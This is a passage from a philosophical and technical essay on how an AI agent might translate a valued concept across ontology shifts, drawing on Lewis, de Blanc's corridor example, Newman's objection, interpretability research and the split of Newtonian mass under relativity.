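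When two or more things still fit equally well, Lewis says that the term names nothing and the theory is false. He disagrees with Rudolf Carnap, whose account implies that the term names one of the fits without settling which. Lewis argues that scientists can reasonably hope for a unique fit, though the history of Newtonian mass suggests that they don't always get one. His rule may be tolerable in the philosophy of science, but it is a bad rule for a concept that an agent values. It would treat a word with two good successors as naming nothing, like "phlogiston", and an agent whose goal used that word would assign a utility of 0 to every state it believes possible, as the diamond maximiser did at the start. An agent that finds two good fits has reason to consider which one deserves the value, or whether both do.

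Because theories keep changing slightly, the agent must also decide which version of its old theory to write down. Lewis considers two policies and endorses neither. If a term always takes its definition from the current version, its meaning shifts with every revision and nobody notices. If it keeps the definition from the first version, historians of physics know more than physicists about what "electron" means, and the term still refers to something after the theory is corrected only because an approximate fit to the definition is enough. The second policy looks safer for an agent that expects many ontology shifts. Under the first, a long series of small revisions could greatly change the meaning of "diamond" without any one step looking like a change of goal.

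### De Blanc's two-way translation

In one of Lewis's examples, a theory describes how a machine behaves but not what it is made of. For instance, in state 1 a certain input sends the machine to state 2 and produces a certain output. Later someone opens the machine and finds the mechanical states that fit the theory. De Blanc's algorithm for ontological crises works on models of the same form, but with probabilities, and it measures the error in the fit instead of only judging whether the states fit.

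Each of his models has a finite number of hidden states. At every time step the agent performs an action, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor signal that depends on the new state. A model with $n$ states therefore consists of one $n \times n$ transition matrix $T^x$ for each action $x$, and one output matrix $A$ with a row for each signal. Every column is a probability distribution. For example, column 2 of $T^x$ gives the probability of each next state if the agent does $x$ in state 2.

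In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. In the matrix for moving right, column 1 has a 1 in row 2, column 2 has a 1 in row 3, and column 3 has a 1 in row 4. Column 4 also has a 1 in row 4, because an agent on the last square stays there. In the output matrix, columns 2 and 3 are identical because the two inner squares look the same to the agent.

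The agent's goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares.

The translation map $\phi$, from new states to old ones, is here a matrix with four rows and five columns. A second map, $\psi$, goes from old states to new ones. (De Blanc writes it as $\phi^{-1}$, though it need not be a true inverse.) He wants the two maps to let each model simulate the other, which computer scientists call bisimulation. For every action $x$ this means

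$$\psi\, T_0^x\, \phi \approx T_1^x, \qquad \phi\, T_1^x\, \psi \approx T_0^x,$$

where the subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. Read from right to left, the first condition tells the agent to take a new state, translate it into the old model, let the old model predict the result of the action, and translate the prediction back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The models should also agree about what the agent will see:

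$$A_0\,\phi \approx A_1, \qquad A_1\,\psi \approx A_0.$$

De Blanc measures the mismatch by Kullback-Leibler divergence. If $p$ is the true distribution and $q$ the approximation, the divergence is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

It is zero when the two agree, it grows as $q$ gives less probability to what really happens, and it is infinite if $q$ rules out something that $p$ allows. The total error adds up the divergences for all the columns in all the conditions:

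$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\|\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\|A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\|\phi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\|A_1\psi).$$

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the dimensions clash. This version follows de Blanc's description in words.)

He searched for good maps by hill-climbing, which means starting from random numbers and making small changes that reduce the error. The search got stuck in several different places, and the best of ten runs gave this version of $\phi$:

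| New square | Old square it translates to |
|---|---|
| First (left end) | First (left end) |
| Second | Second |
| Third (middle) | Second with probability 0.503, third with probability 0.496 |
| Fourth | Third |
| Fifth (right end) | Fourth (right end) |

Only the new middle square has no clear counterpart. The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1. Applying the map to them gives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end. De Blanc thinks this is the most plausible answer, though he allows a weaker case for the square one step short of the end, since the corridor is longer than the agent expected.

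The map simulates the agent's movement less accurately than this result suggests. An agent that moves right from the new middle square lands on the fourth square. The route through the old model gives that square a probability of only 0.36, and gives about 0.5 to the right end, because the old corridor is one square shorter. The divergence for that column is about 1.5 bits. The prediction from the second square is even worse, with a probability of 0.28 on the correct square. De Blanc observes that mapping from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point, but the middle square returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, less often than it returns as either neighbour.

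None of this hurts the agent, because its goal concerns only the right end, where the translation is exact. The total error weights every state equally, regardless of the agent's goal, so its size doesn't show whether a concept the agent values has survived the translation. The search also always returns a best map, even in cases like phlogiston, and de Blanc sets no level of error at which the agent should conclude that nothing matches.

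Still, a map between whole states can translate "this log is full of phlogiston" into a state of the new model even if nothing in that model corresponds to phlogiston. This is an advantage over Lewis's method, which has to find a thing that the name refers to.

### Newman's objection

Both methods compare patterns of relations, and according to an old argument, such patterns are far too easy to find. Bertrand Russell claimed in 1927 that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that knowing only its structure amounts to knowing almost nothing about it.

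Newman first explains what it means for two systems to have the same structure. If we draw a dot for each person in a group and a line between the dots of any two who know each other, the people and the dots have the same structure. This is because we can pair them one to one so that two people know each other exactly when a line joins their dots. They share this structure even though people are nothing like dots and knowing someone is nothing like a line of ink.

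His argument is then short.

1. Suppose all we know of the unperceived world is that *some* relation gives it the structure $W$.
2. A relation, as Russell defined it, is any set of pairs (or triples, and so on) of objects.
3. For any collection with the right number of members, some set of pairs has the structure $W$.
4. So all we know of the unperceived world is how many things are in it.

The third step follows from counting. Four objects form 16 ordered pairs, so there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ two-place relations among them, and these include every structure that one such relation could give to four objects.

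Russell might answer that most of those relations are fictitious, just lists of pairs with nothing else in common. Newman replies that genuine relations are nearly as easy to find. If we name the four objects $a$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, then "has a name from a different alphabet" is a genuine relation that links the first object to each of the others. The defender then has to say that only *important* relations count, but a bare structure doesn't determine which relations are important.

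Newman's argument would defeat the causal criterion if the criterion compared only bare structure. If every word of the cholera theory were replaced with a variable, including "swallow", "boil" and "water", the theory would reduce to the claim that some things stand in some relations. A tea set with enough pieces would satisfy that claim. On a milder reading of Newman, the objection leaves us with more knowledge than this. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* argues that Russell's view can also mean that we know a particular structure completely, except for which objects occupy which places in it. That would be real knowledge, but an agent often needs to know which objects those are.

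The corridor shows why, since it looks the same from either end. A map that reverses the corridor, sending the new right end to the old left end, preserves its structure. If the agent may also swap the names of its two actions and of its two end-of-corridor signals, this mirror map has the same error as the map de Blanc published. An agent that used it to translate the goal of reaching the right end would walk to the left end and stop there, treating the goal as achieved.

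De Blanc's agent can't do this, because he treats its actions and signals as fixed features of its body. In the new model, the agent is certain to see the right-end signal at the right end. Under the mirror map, the old model predicts the left-end signal there and gives the right-end signal zero probability, so the error is infinite. Fixing either the actions or the signals would be enough to rule out the mirror map. If only the actions were fixed, the map would still fail, because "right" would have to move the agent left.

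Newman's own solution is similar. He concludes that Russell must admit direct knowledge of at least one relation, roughly adjacency in space and time, and can then say that the world has the structure $W$ with respect to *that* relation. Lewis's O-terms serve the same purpose on a larger scale. He defends them against John Winnie's proof that every theory has several fits. The proof depends on letting a phrase like "is bigger than" change its meaning when it applies to things too small to see, and Lewis sees no reason to allow that. Later defenders of Russell's position have argued similarly using words such as "extended", which apply to both observable and unobservable things. Demopoulos, one of their critics, holds that even this adds nothing to a theory's observable content except a claim about how many things there are.

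For an agent, anchors help match only the states that are connected to them. Suppose a coin lies heads up or tails up in a box that nobody can open, and no action or signal ever depends on which. Under de Blanc's measure, a map that swaps the two cases has no more error than one that matches them correctly. If the agent cares which way up the coin lies, the translation could therefore reverse its preference. Most things people value leave more traces than the coin does, but past suffering that has left no record might not.

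### When the map does the work

Fixing the inputs and outputs is not enough to identify a concept if the map between the two models can be arbitrarily complicated. The clearest demonstration comes from research on whether a neural network, which computes with millions of numbers, carries out a short algorithm with named variables. The algorithm corresponds to the old model in an ontology shift, the network corresponds to the new one, and an "alignment map" translates between them.

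Researchers usually test whether a network implements an algorithm by intervening on its internal state. They run the network on one input, replace the part of its state thought to hold one of the algorithm's variables with what that part held for a different input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if there are no limits on the alignment map, which matches the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, any network that solves a task passes this test for any algorithm that solves it. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, that no layer loses information about the input, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

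This holds because, if an internal state preserves everything about the input, a complicated enough map can itself calculate the algorithm's variable from that state, whether or not the network ever does. The map can then pick out an internal state that leads to the required output.

Their experiments go further than the theorem. In one, the task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The algorithm had a single inner variable, which recorded the order of the names. Flexible maps matched it perfectly to language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps, which are limited to operations such as rotating the space of internal states, came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model. This suggests allowing only simple maps, but Sutter and colleagues see a dilemma.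 Networks may store some things in complicated ways that simple maps would miss, and nobody has a principled rule for how complicated a map may be.

Even a simple linear map can mislead a causal test. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with an imaginary language model that correctly matches verbs to subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". The paper then adds a neuron that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman but connects to nothing downstream, so the model behaves exactly as before. But a linear map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls singular and plural verbs, and under the causal test the model then seems to make verbs plural when the subject is a woman.

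They then found something similar in a real model doing addition. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 requires carrying a one, whereas 18 + 11 = 29 does not. Replacing the supposed "carry" variable in the first sum with its value from the second should therefore turn 91 into 81. Using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they found a feature that controlled the answers in this way. Yet when they deleted the two dimensions the feature used, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The map had apparently combined a direction that registers a carry with an unrelated direction that shifts the answer by ten. The small drop is strong evidence that the model was not using this feature to add, though it is not conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

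A valued concept could be misidentified in the same way. If "the dog is healthy" had a causal role in the old model, an agent free to construct any variable in the new model could build one that registers one thing, controls another, and passes every test of the role without corresponding to the dog's health. De Blanc's setup offers some protection because the same pair of maps must work before and after every action, whereas the 2025 theorem allows a different map for each layer of a network. But he doesn't limit how strange the maps can be.

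Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) find the theorem less troubling in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They note that Hilary Putnam and John Searle used similar arguments to show that loose definitions of computation make the notion trivial. They say that even a contrived map gives its user real control over the system, so they accept that the network carries out the algorithm. But the map may lack explanatory value, which they judge by whether the match holds on new cases. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes are the same, whether two faces have the same expression, and whether the two pairs are alike in this respect. If the child has a general variable for sameness, it should also work for a pair of arrows. Contrived maps tend to fail this kind of test. In the experiment with Juana and Kristi, Sutter and colleagues found that a map trained on one set of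 names did badly on sentences with other names.

This gives the agent a practical test. It can choose a translation map using some of the old model's predictions, then reject the map if it fails on the rest. This should remove most of the contrived maps, and it requires no prior theory of which maps are simple. However, the test can only use cases that the old model covers. A carbon-14 atom reacts almost exactly as other carbon does and then, after some thousands of years, turns into nitrogen, which is impossible for any atom in the atomic model. Testing the map on held-back predictions about diamonds won't settle whether the agent should keep translating that atom as carbon.

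## One old concept with two candidates: mass from Newton to Einstein

Two translation maps can both pass every test that the old model allows. Physicists faced this problem with mass.

In Newton's mechanics, a body's mass is the ratio of its momentum to its velocity. All observers also agree on its value. When a ball rolls along the aisle of a moving train, a passenger and a guard on the platform will disagree about its velocity and momentum, but they will get the same number when they divide the momentum by the velocity.

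In special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, no quantity has both properties. Momentum increases faster than velocity:

$$p = \gamma m v, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. The $m$ in this formula is the rest mass (or proper mass), which is the mass a body has for someone travelling alongside it. All observers agree on a body's rest mass, but it isn't the ratio of momentum to velocity. That ratio is $\gamma m$, the relativistic mass, and observers disagree about it because they disagree about how fast the body is moving.

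The Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 km/s, or one ten-thousandth of the speed of light. At that speed $\gamma$ is about $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(v/c)^2$, so the two masses differ by about 5 parts in a billion, or five micrograms in a kilogram. At 0.6 of the speed of light, $\gamma$ is $1/0.8 = 1.25$, and they differ by 25 per cent. For two centuries physicists applied the word "mass" to pendulums, cannonballs and planets, so they could not distinguish the two quantities using familiar cases.

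Their other beliefs about mass don't settle the matter either. They believed, for instance, that total mass stays the same in a collision. Suppose two lumps of clay, each with a rest mass of 1 kg, fly at each other at 0.6 of light speed and stick together. Their relativistic masses add up to 2.5 kg. Afterwards the clay is at rest and, if no heat has escaped, its mass is 2.5 kg on either definition. Total relativistic mass has stayed the same, while total rest mass has risen from 2 kg to 2.5 kg, so this belief favours relativistic mass.

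Newtonians also believed that mass is the ratio of force to acceleration, but neither quantity always equals that ratio. *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change* (Rivadulla, 2004) gives the ratio as $\gamma^3 m$ for a force along the direction of motion and $\gamma m$ for a force perpendicular to it. For an object with a rest mass of 1 kg moving at 0.6 of the speed of light, the ratios are 1.95 kg and 1.25 kg. Einstein defined separate "longitudinal" and "transverse" masses in 1905, but Petkov notes in *On Relativistic Mass* that he later avoided the concept of relativistic mass altogether.

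### Field's partial denotation

The philosopher Hartry Field argued in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) that Newton's word "mass" partially denoted each of the two quantities and fully denoted neither. His main example in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000) is the earlier split between mass and weight. Physicists before Newton did not distinguish the two, because they are almost exactly proportional at the Earth's surface. But a 30 kg rock on the Moon has three times the mass of a 10 kg rock on Earth and only about half the weight, so it is unclear whether the Moon rock is "heavier" in the sense people used before Newton.

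Field thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether "heavier" stood for greater mass or greater weight before Newton. Some of what people said then fits mass better and some fits weight better. Neither fits clearly better overall, and no third relation fits better than these two. If the word stood for nothing, nobody before Newton ever said anything true by calling one thing heavier than another, which Field finds hard to accept. He concludes that the word "sort of stood for" both relations. Newton in effect discovered this about "heavier", as Einstein later did about "more massive".

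To determine whether an old sentence is true, we evaluate it twice, once with each candidate in place of the old term. The sentence is determinately true if it is true both times and determinately false if it is false both times. If the results differ, it has no determinate truth value.

| Newtonian sentence | If "mass" is rest mass | If "mass" is relativistic mass | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun has more mass than the Earth | True | True | Determinately true |
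| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True | None |
| All observers agree on a body's mass | True | False | None |
| Momentum is mass times velocity, and all observers agree on a body's mass | False | False | Determinately false |

"Mass" must have the same reading throughout the last sentence. The whole sentence is determinately false because no quantity has both properties, although neither half is determinately false on its own. On this account, Newtonian mechanics is false, as it should be, but what Newtonians said about the Sun is still true. Under Lewis's rule for ties, "mass" would have named nothing, and the sentence about the Sun would not have been true either.

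Field's conclusion depends on old usage supporting the two candidates about equally. If Newtonians had treated one property of mass as essential and the other as a by-product, the word would have denoted the quantity with the essential property. John Earman replied to Field in 1977 that there is strong evidence the word denoted rest mass all along. Field's argument would also fail if a third candidate fitted old usage better than both.

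Field also can't rely on the vagueness of scientific definitions to show that a term's reference is indeterminate. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, accepts that definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise, but argues that this does not normally make the terms' reference indeterminate. Field needs two good candidates for what the term refers to, which relativity supplies for mass.

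Some philosophers hold that such questions always have an answer, even if nobody can ever find it, so "heavier" must really have meant either mass or weight. Field finds this "beyond belief". He accepts that nobody could ever learn some facts, such as certain details of the inside of a black hole, but he doesn't think the old meaning of "heavier" is one of them. This seems right. The unknown facts about a black hole are about its inside, but it is hard to say what a hidden fact about Newton's meaning would consist in once we know everything he said and did.

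### Kuhn on terms that cannot be translated

Field's rule assumes that we can replace "mass" with a term from relativity and then check whether the sentence is true. Thomas Kuhn, in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, argued that no replacement works for some statements of an old theory.

According to Kuhn, students learn "mass" together with "force" and "weight", from laws and worked examples rather than from a definition. One student may learn what mass is through Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, and then find by observation that gravity is proportional to mass. Another may learn it through the law of gravity and then find the second law by observation. The two will agree about the mass of every body as long as the world behaves as they expect.

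Suppose astronomers then find that the Moon's orbit doesn't fit the theory. The student who learned "mass" through the second law can consider changing the law of gravity, but can't give up the second law without giving up the meaning of "mass". The other student is in the opposite position. If the only remedy is to change both laws, neither student can state that remedy in Newtonian terms. Physicists who make the change anyway end up with new concepts under the old names.

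Kuhn thought that a historian can still understand Newton by learning his vocabulary as one learns a foreign language and keeping it apart from modern physics. But a translator has to decide what to preserve, and Kuhn held that responsible translators can decide differently without either being simply wrong. In an earlier and stronger passage, which Norton (2010) reproduces in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, Kuhn insisted that Newtonian and Einsteinian mass are different even at low speeds, where physicists can measure them in the same way.

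One can reach such a strong view by assuming that a term's reference depends on all the other terms in its theory. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) explains that every term in a false theory would then refer to nothing. Kuhn and others instead held that each theory describes its own reality. That is a lot to accept to keep the assumption, and it is more natural to conclude that a term can still refer to something when part of its theory is false.

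Neither Kuhn nor Field believes that "mass" has one correct translation. But Kuhn applied his claim to more than laws such as the one about momentum. He thought it mattered even more for statements that their authors took to be merely descriptive, and the sentence about the Sun looks like one of those. By Field's rule, that sentence is determinately true because it stays true whichever successor we substitute for "mass". A translation may lose some of what a Newtonian associated with the word, but it's hard to see how that loss could affect whether the sentence is true.

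Norton thinks a small change in theory shifts a term's reference only if there is something nearby for the term to refer to instead. If a bag of 5-gram coins weighs 51 grams, we conclude that it holds ten coins, because it can't hold 10.2. Norton calls a set of possible referents "sparse" when it has gaps like this, and "dense" when it has none, as with the fractions on a number line. He argues that scientific realists should regard the possible referents of scientific terms as sparse. Newton's theory and Einstein's agree almost exactly about the mass of the Moon at low speeds, and Norton thinks this is enough for both to be about the same property.

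This is a good answer to Kuhn but not to Field. Norton describes the property loosely as a body's resistance to acceleration, and at least two quantities in relativity come close to that description. In the coin example, Field's claim is equivalent to saying that the bag weighs 52.5 grams, halfway between the weights of ten and eleven coins.

### The case for rest mass

Rivadulla argues that "mass" kept its reference when physicists moved from Newton to Einstein. In relativity, a body's energy $E$ and momentum $p$ both depend on the observer, but this combination of them doesn't:

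$$m^2c^2 = (E/c)^2 - p^2.$$

In units where $c = 1$, a one-kilogram body moving at 0.6 of the speed of light has an energy of 1.25 and a momentum of 0.75. The square of its mass is the square of its energy minus the square of its momentum, $1.5625 - 0.5625 = 1$, so its mass is 1. An observer who sees the same body at rest gets an energy of 1, a momentum of 0, and therefore the same mass. Rivadulla holds that Einstein was talking about the same quantity as Newton and discovered new facts about it. The factor $\gamma$ belongs to momentum and energy, and relativistic mass is redundant.

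He argues mainly against Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who had contrasted classical mass, as a property of the body alone, with relativistic mass, which depends on the observer. The argument is strong against them, because rest mass is also a property of the body alone. It is weaker against Field, because it shows that rest mass has one of the properties Newtonians attributed to mass, but someone could argue for relativistic mass in the same way, starting from momentum. The historian of physics Max Jammer wrote in 2000 that he still saw no compelling reason to identify rest mass with Newtonian mass.

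There is a way to give rest mass both properties. Rivadulla writes momentum as rest mass times "four-velocity", a quantity in which $\gamma v$ appears where Newton had $v$. The choice comes down to where one puts the brackets:

$$p = (\gamma m)\,v = m\,(\gamma v).$$

In the first version, velocity has its usual meaning and mass is relativistic mass. In the second, mass is rest mass, and "velocity" means the distance an observer measures divided by the time on the traveller's own clock. A traveller moving at 0.6 of light speed in the usual sense has a velocity of 0.75 of light speed in this second sense. Newtonians believed in only one kind of time, so they had no reason to distinguish the two velocities.

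The second version therefore keeps "mass" as one concept by dividing "velocity" into two. Lewis's method would rule this out, because velocity is an O-term, a word that physicists understood before they had a theory of mass. Kuhn also says that students must be able to describe velocities before they can learn Newtonian mechanics. But an agent that translates its whole model at once, as de Blanc's does, has no O-terms, so it could put the brackets in either place.

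### Reference within a theory's range

Another approach avoids choosing between the two masses. Rivat (2025), in *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer*, wants a way to tell which of a theory's terms refer while scientists still hold the theory. His answer is that a term refers only to things that we can specify within the range of conditions where the theory makes accurate predictions. The term also has to meet three conditions:

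- scientists use it for the cause of some observed phenomena within that range;
- its referent fits the theory's core explanation of those phenomena;
- that explanation is itself limited to the same range.

Rivat's clearest example is the atomic nucleus. In the early 1910s, Ernest Rutherford's team fired charged particles at thin metal foils and found that some bounced back. Rutherford explained this by proposing that each atom has a small, dense positive charge at its centre. On Rivat's account, "nucleus" referred to that compact charge but not to individual neutrons, because the particles lacked the energy to reveal finer structure.

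The same treatment works well for mass, although Rivat doesn't apply it there. Newtonian mechanics is accurate for bodies much slower than light, and within that range physicists using Newtonian instruments could not tell the two masses apart. So "mass" could refer to a property of slow bodies without referring to anything that distinguishes the two masses at high speed. In *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, Hao defends the related idea that a causal description can survive a change of theory if it includes the relevant experimental conditions.

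Rivat also describes how physicists can allow in advance for whatever a theory leaves out. They pick a scale at which it may fail and add correction terms with unknown coefficients. He does this for gravity, and a cautious Newtonian could have done it for momentum:

$$p = mv\left(1 + a_1\frac{v^2}{v_0^2} + a_2\frac{v^4}{v_0^4} + \dots\right).$$

Here $v_0$ is the speed at which Newtonian mechanics may fail. Relativity later supplied the values $v_0 = c$, $a_1 = 1/2$ and $a_2 = 3/8$. At ordinary speeds the corrections are tiny whatever the coefficients are, which is why so much of what Newtonians said about mass survived.

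But nothing in the formula determines whether the bracket belongs to the mass or to the law of momentum. On Rivat's account, the Newtonians' word "mass" referred to something, but how to extend it to a body moving at 0.6 of light speed remains open. It is also debatable whether the word had a single referent even at low speeds, since the orbiting Earth's two masses differ by 5 parts in a billion whether or not anyone can measure the difference. Field could say that the reference was already indeterminate at low speeds, and that the indeterminacy didn't matter.

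### Did physicists discover what "mass" meant?

For much of the twentieth century, many physicists used "mass" to mean relativistic mass, which grows with speed. Max Born wrote that a body's mass becomes infinite at the speed of light. Lev Okun, who campaigned against this usage, blamed its persistence on Wolfgang Pauli's 1921 book on relativity. Rest mass eventually became the usual meaning. Brown (2007) reports in *On the concept of mass in relativity* that the use of relativistic mass had been declining for fifteen years, apparently because of several journal articles against it and the standard practices of particle physics.

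The two sides argued mainly about convenience. According to Brown, the question was how to define "mass" so as to be most logical and least confusing to beginners. T. R. Sandin, who defended relativistic mass, praised the simple picture of nature that it gives and thought that four-velocities and the like make relativity needlessly hard to teach. Einstein, in a letter of 1948, called it preferable to use only rest mass, on the grounds that nobody can define the other kind clearly. (Petkov complains that the usual English version of this letter is misleading, since its advice to "introduce no other mass" is not in the German.)

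These are reasons for adopting a definition, not evidence about what Newton meant. Experiments could not have settled the dispute either. Jammer conceded that physicists could write the equation behind a standard test, the bending of an electron beam, without mentioning variable mass.

Rest mass only partly fits the old description of mass as "quantity of matter". Making a body go faster adds no matter to it, and its rest mass stays the same. But when the two lumps of clay collide, the total rest mass goes up by half a kilogram, though the collision adds no matter.

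Most plausibly, physicists discovered that no quantity has both of the old properties, and then decided which of the two successors should keep the name "mass". Bertrand Russell had given much the same account by 1925. In *Mass, Momentum, Energy, and Action*, a chapter of *The ABC of Relativity*, he wrote that the traditional conception of mass was less definite than people had supposed, and that physicists could remedy this by adopting proper mass. They had good reasons for that choice, but if they had chosen relativistic mass instead, it's hard to see what they would have gotten wrong about Newton.

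### An agent that had valued mass

Suppose an agent with a Newtonian world model adopted the goal of having as much mass as possible in its warehouse, and later switched to a relativistic model. As long as everything in the warehouse moves slowly, rest mass and relativistic mass are nearly equal, so it makes no practical difference which one the agent maximizes. But the new model also lets the agent consider new plans. It could keep a 1.1 kg block of iron on a shelf, or a block with a rest mass of 1 kg racing around a track at 0.6 of light speed. The block on the shelf has more rest mass, but the racing block has more relativistic mass, at 1.25 kg to 1.1 kg.

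Field's rule can be extended from truth to preference. The agent determinately prefers two kilograms on the shelf to one, because two kilograms is more mass under both candidates. It has no determinate preference between the shelf and the track, because the candidates give different rankings. An agent that maximises mass will soon reach such cases, since each kilogram of rest mass has a relativistic mass of about seven kilograms at 99 per cent of light speed.

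Relativistic mass also depends on the observer, and there was no need to specify one in the old goal. If the agent's own measurements count, it can increase the relativistic mass of everything in the warehouse by 25 per cent, without touching any of it, by leaving in a rocket at 0.6 of light speed. This is a good reason to prefer rest mass as the successor for this goal, and it is unrelated to the physicists' reasons.

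Other agents could have good reason to choose differently. Someone who builds crash barriers cares how much momentum a body has at a given velocity, and so should use relativistic mass. Someone who sells iron by the kilogram should use rest mass, because the iron's relativistic mass falls when the delivery van stops, even though the amount of iron stays the same. In a Newtonian world, both could have said they cared about mass without needing to say why. An agent that valued mass purely for its own sake would have no such reason for choosing between the two.

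The agent could use a probabilistic translation map that gives each candidate a weight of 0.5. But if Field is right, no fact settles whether "mass" meant rest mass, so 0.5 is not the probability that it did. The agent has to choose the weights as a compromise between two goals. If there were a hidden fact about the old meaning, 0.5 could be an ordinary probability, though no evidence would ever change it.

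Some splits need no response. Field borrows an example from Robert Brandom about an isolated community that has its own names for the two square roots of −1. We can't say which is our $i$ and which is $-i$, because swapping the two throughout mathematics leaves every true sentence true. No goal that the community could state in purely mathematical terms would depend on the answer. The two masses are not interchangeable in this way. Only relativistic mass increases with speed, so an agent that picks the wrong mass for its purposes may take the wrong action.

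The agent's new concept can still split even if it chooses rest mass. Suppose the two fast lumps of clay are bouncing back and forth inside a sealed box. The rest masses of the lumps add up to 2 kg, but the lumps contribute 2.5 kg to the rest mass of the box as a whole. In Newtonian mechanics, the mass of the whole always equals the sum of the masses of its parts. Now the agent has to decide which of the two it cares about. If it chooses the mass of the whole, heating its warehouse will slightly increase the mass it cares about.

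That split is visible in the agent's current model, but Field thinks that our own best theories probably contain others that we can't yet describe. His example is the Ricci tensor, a quantity in Einstein's theory of gravity. Physicists generally expect it to make no sense at very small scales, but they still use it because they don't know what should replace it. Steve Leeds objects that we can sensibly call an earlier theory's terms indeterminate, but not our own. But Newtonians were not protected from having indeterminate terms, and an agent that expects further ontology shifts has little reason to think that it is.

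## Same compression of data: real patterns

Under the compression criterion, a candidate is the same concept as one the agent valued if both capture the same regularity in the agent's data. The criterion builds on the kind of usefulness that Newton's mass still has. Physicists found more than a century ago that nothing has both of the properties Newton's mass was supposed to have. Engineers still calculate with it because one number per body predicts how trucks and cranes move, and relativistic corrections would only add work.

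The idea of a real pattern comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wanted to know whether beliefs exist. A brain scan shows neurons and no beliefs, yet people predict each other very well by attributing beliefs to one another. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argued that beliefs are real in the same way as a pattern in noisy data.

### Bar codes in noise

Each picture has ten rows of ninety dots. Every row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, which makes five black bars. Dennett's program then reversed some of the dots at random, from 1 per cent in the clearest picture to 50 per cent in the worst.

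In Dennett's example, sending a picture of bars dot by dot takes 900 bits. He calls this full listing the bit map. A shorter message might describe the bars and then list the exceptions. By his definition, a pattern exists in some data if there is a more efficient description than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

The length of that description depends on the noise. If each dot has probability $p$ of being reversed, the best possible code for the exceptions needs an average of

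$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per dot.

| Dots reversed | Bits per dot | Bits for 900 dots | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 0.91 | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 1 | 900 | 0 |

The sender also has to state the rule for the bars. If that takes 50 bits, the bar code still saves 27 bits at 33 per cent noise, but at 50 per cent noise it makes the message longer.

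These figures assume a good code. Identifying each reversed dot by its number takes almost 10 bits per dot. That works for nine reversed dots, but at 25 per cent noise it takes more than 2,000 bits, while the bit map takes only 900. The pattern still exists at that noise level because a better code can describe the picture in fewer bits than the bit map. The sender and receiver can't shorten the description by agreeing in advance that the letter F stands for one whole picture, because Dennett requires a system that can handle every possible picture of 900 dots, and names for all of them would be as long as the bit map.

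Dennett denies that the pattern is there in the picture with 50 per cent noise, although the same program produced that picture from the same bars. He also made bars by a quite different process, sharpening the edges of blurred clusters of dots, and he thinks it can be rational to describe the result as bar code too. Compression therefore differs from causal role, because one process can leave a pattern or destroy it, and different processes can leave the same pattern.

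### Gliders

Dennett's next example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells, each on or off, that changes in ticks. If exactly three of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell is on at the next tick. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise it is off.

The glider is an arrangement of five cells that returns to its original shape after four ticks, shifted one cell diagonally. After eight ticks, it occupies none of its original cells. Ladyman writes in *Patterns All The Way Up* that gliders persist "only structurally".

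Suppose an agent valued a certain glider and then adopted a model that contains only cells. The agent can still find its glider as a travelling shape, even though no cell moves and no fixed set of cells is the glider, because that shape made the data easy to describe. Listing every cell in one frame of a 1,000-by-1,000 grid takes a million bits, while giving the glider's position, direction and stage in its cycle takes about 24. To predict the grid 400 ticks later, the agent could update every cell 400 times, or it could shift each of the glider's coordinates by 100. The shortcut works only if the glider doesn't run into stray cells, which can destroy it.

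### Ladyman and Ross's stricter definition

Any saving at all makes a pattern real for Dennett. James Ladyman and Don Ross wanted fewer real patterns, and in their book *Every Thing Must Go* (2007) they used a stricter definition to say what exists in every science, including physics. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, examine it term by term. It amounts to three conditions:

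1. The pattern is projectible, meaning that it supports calculations about cases nobody has observed yet.
2. A model of the pattern carries information about some data in an encoding with less logical depth than the bit map. Logical depth is the number of steps needed to produce the data from the shortest program for them.
3. No physically possible device could calculate those data from another real pattern of lower logical depth.

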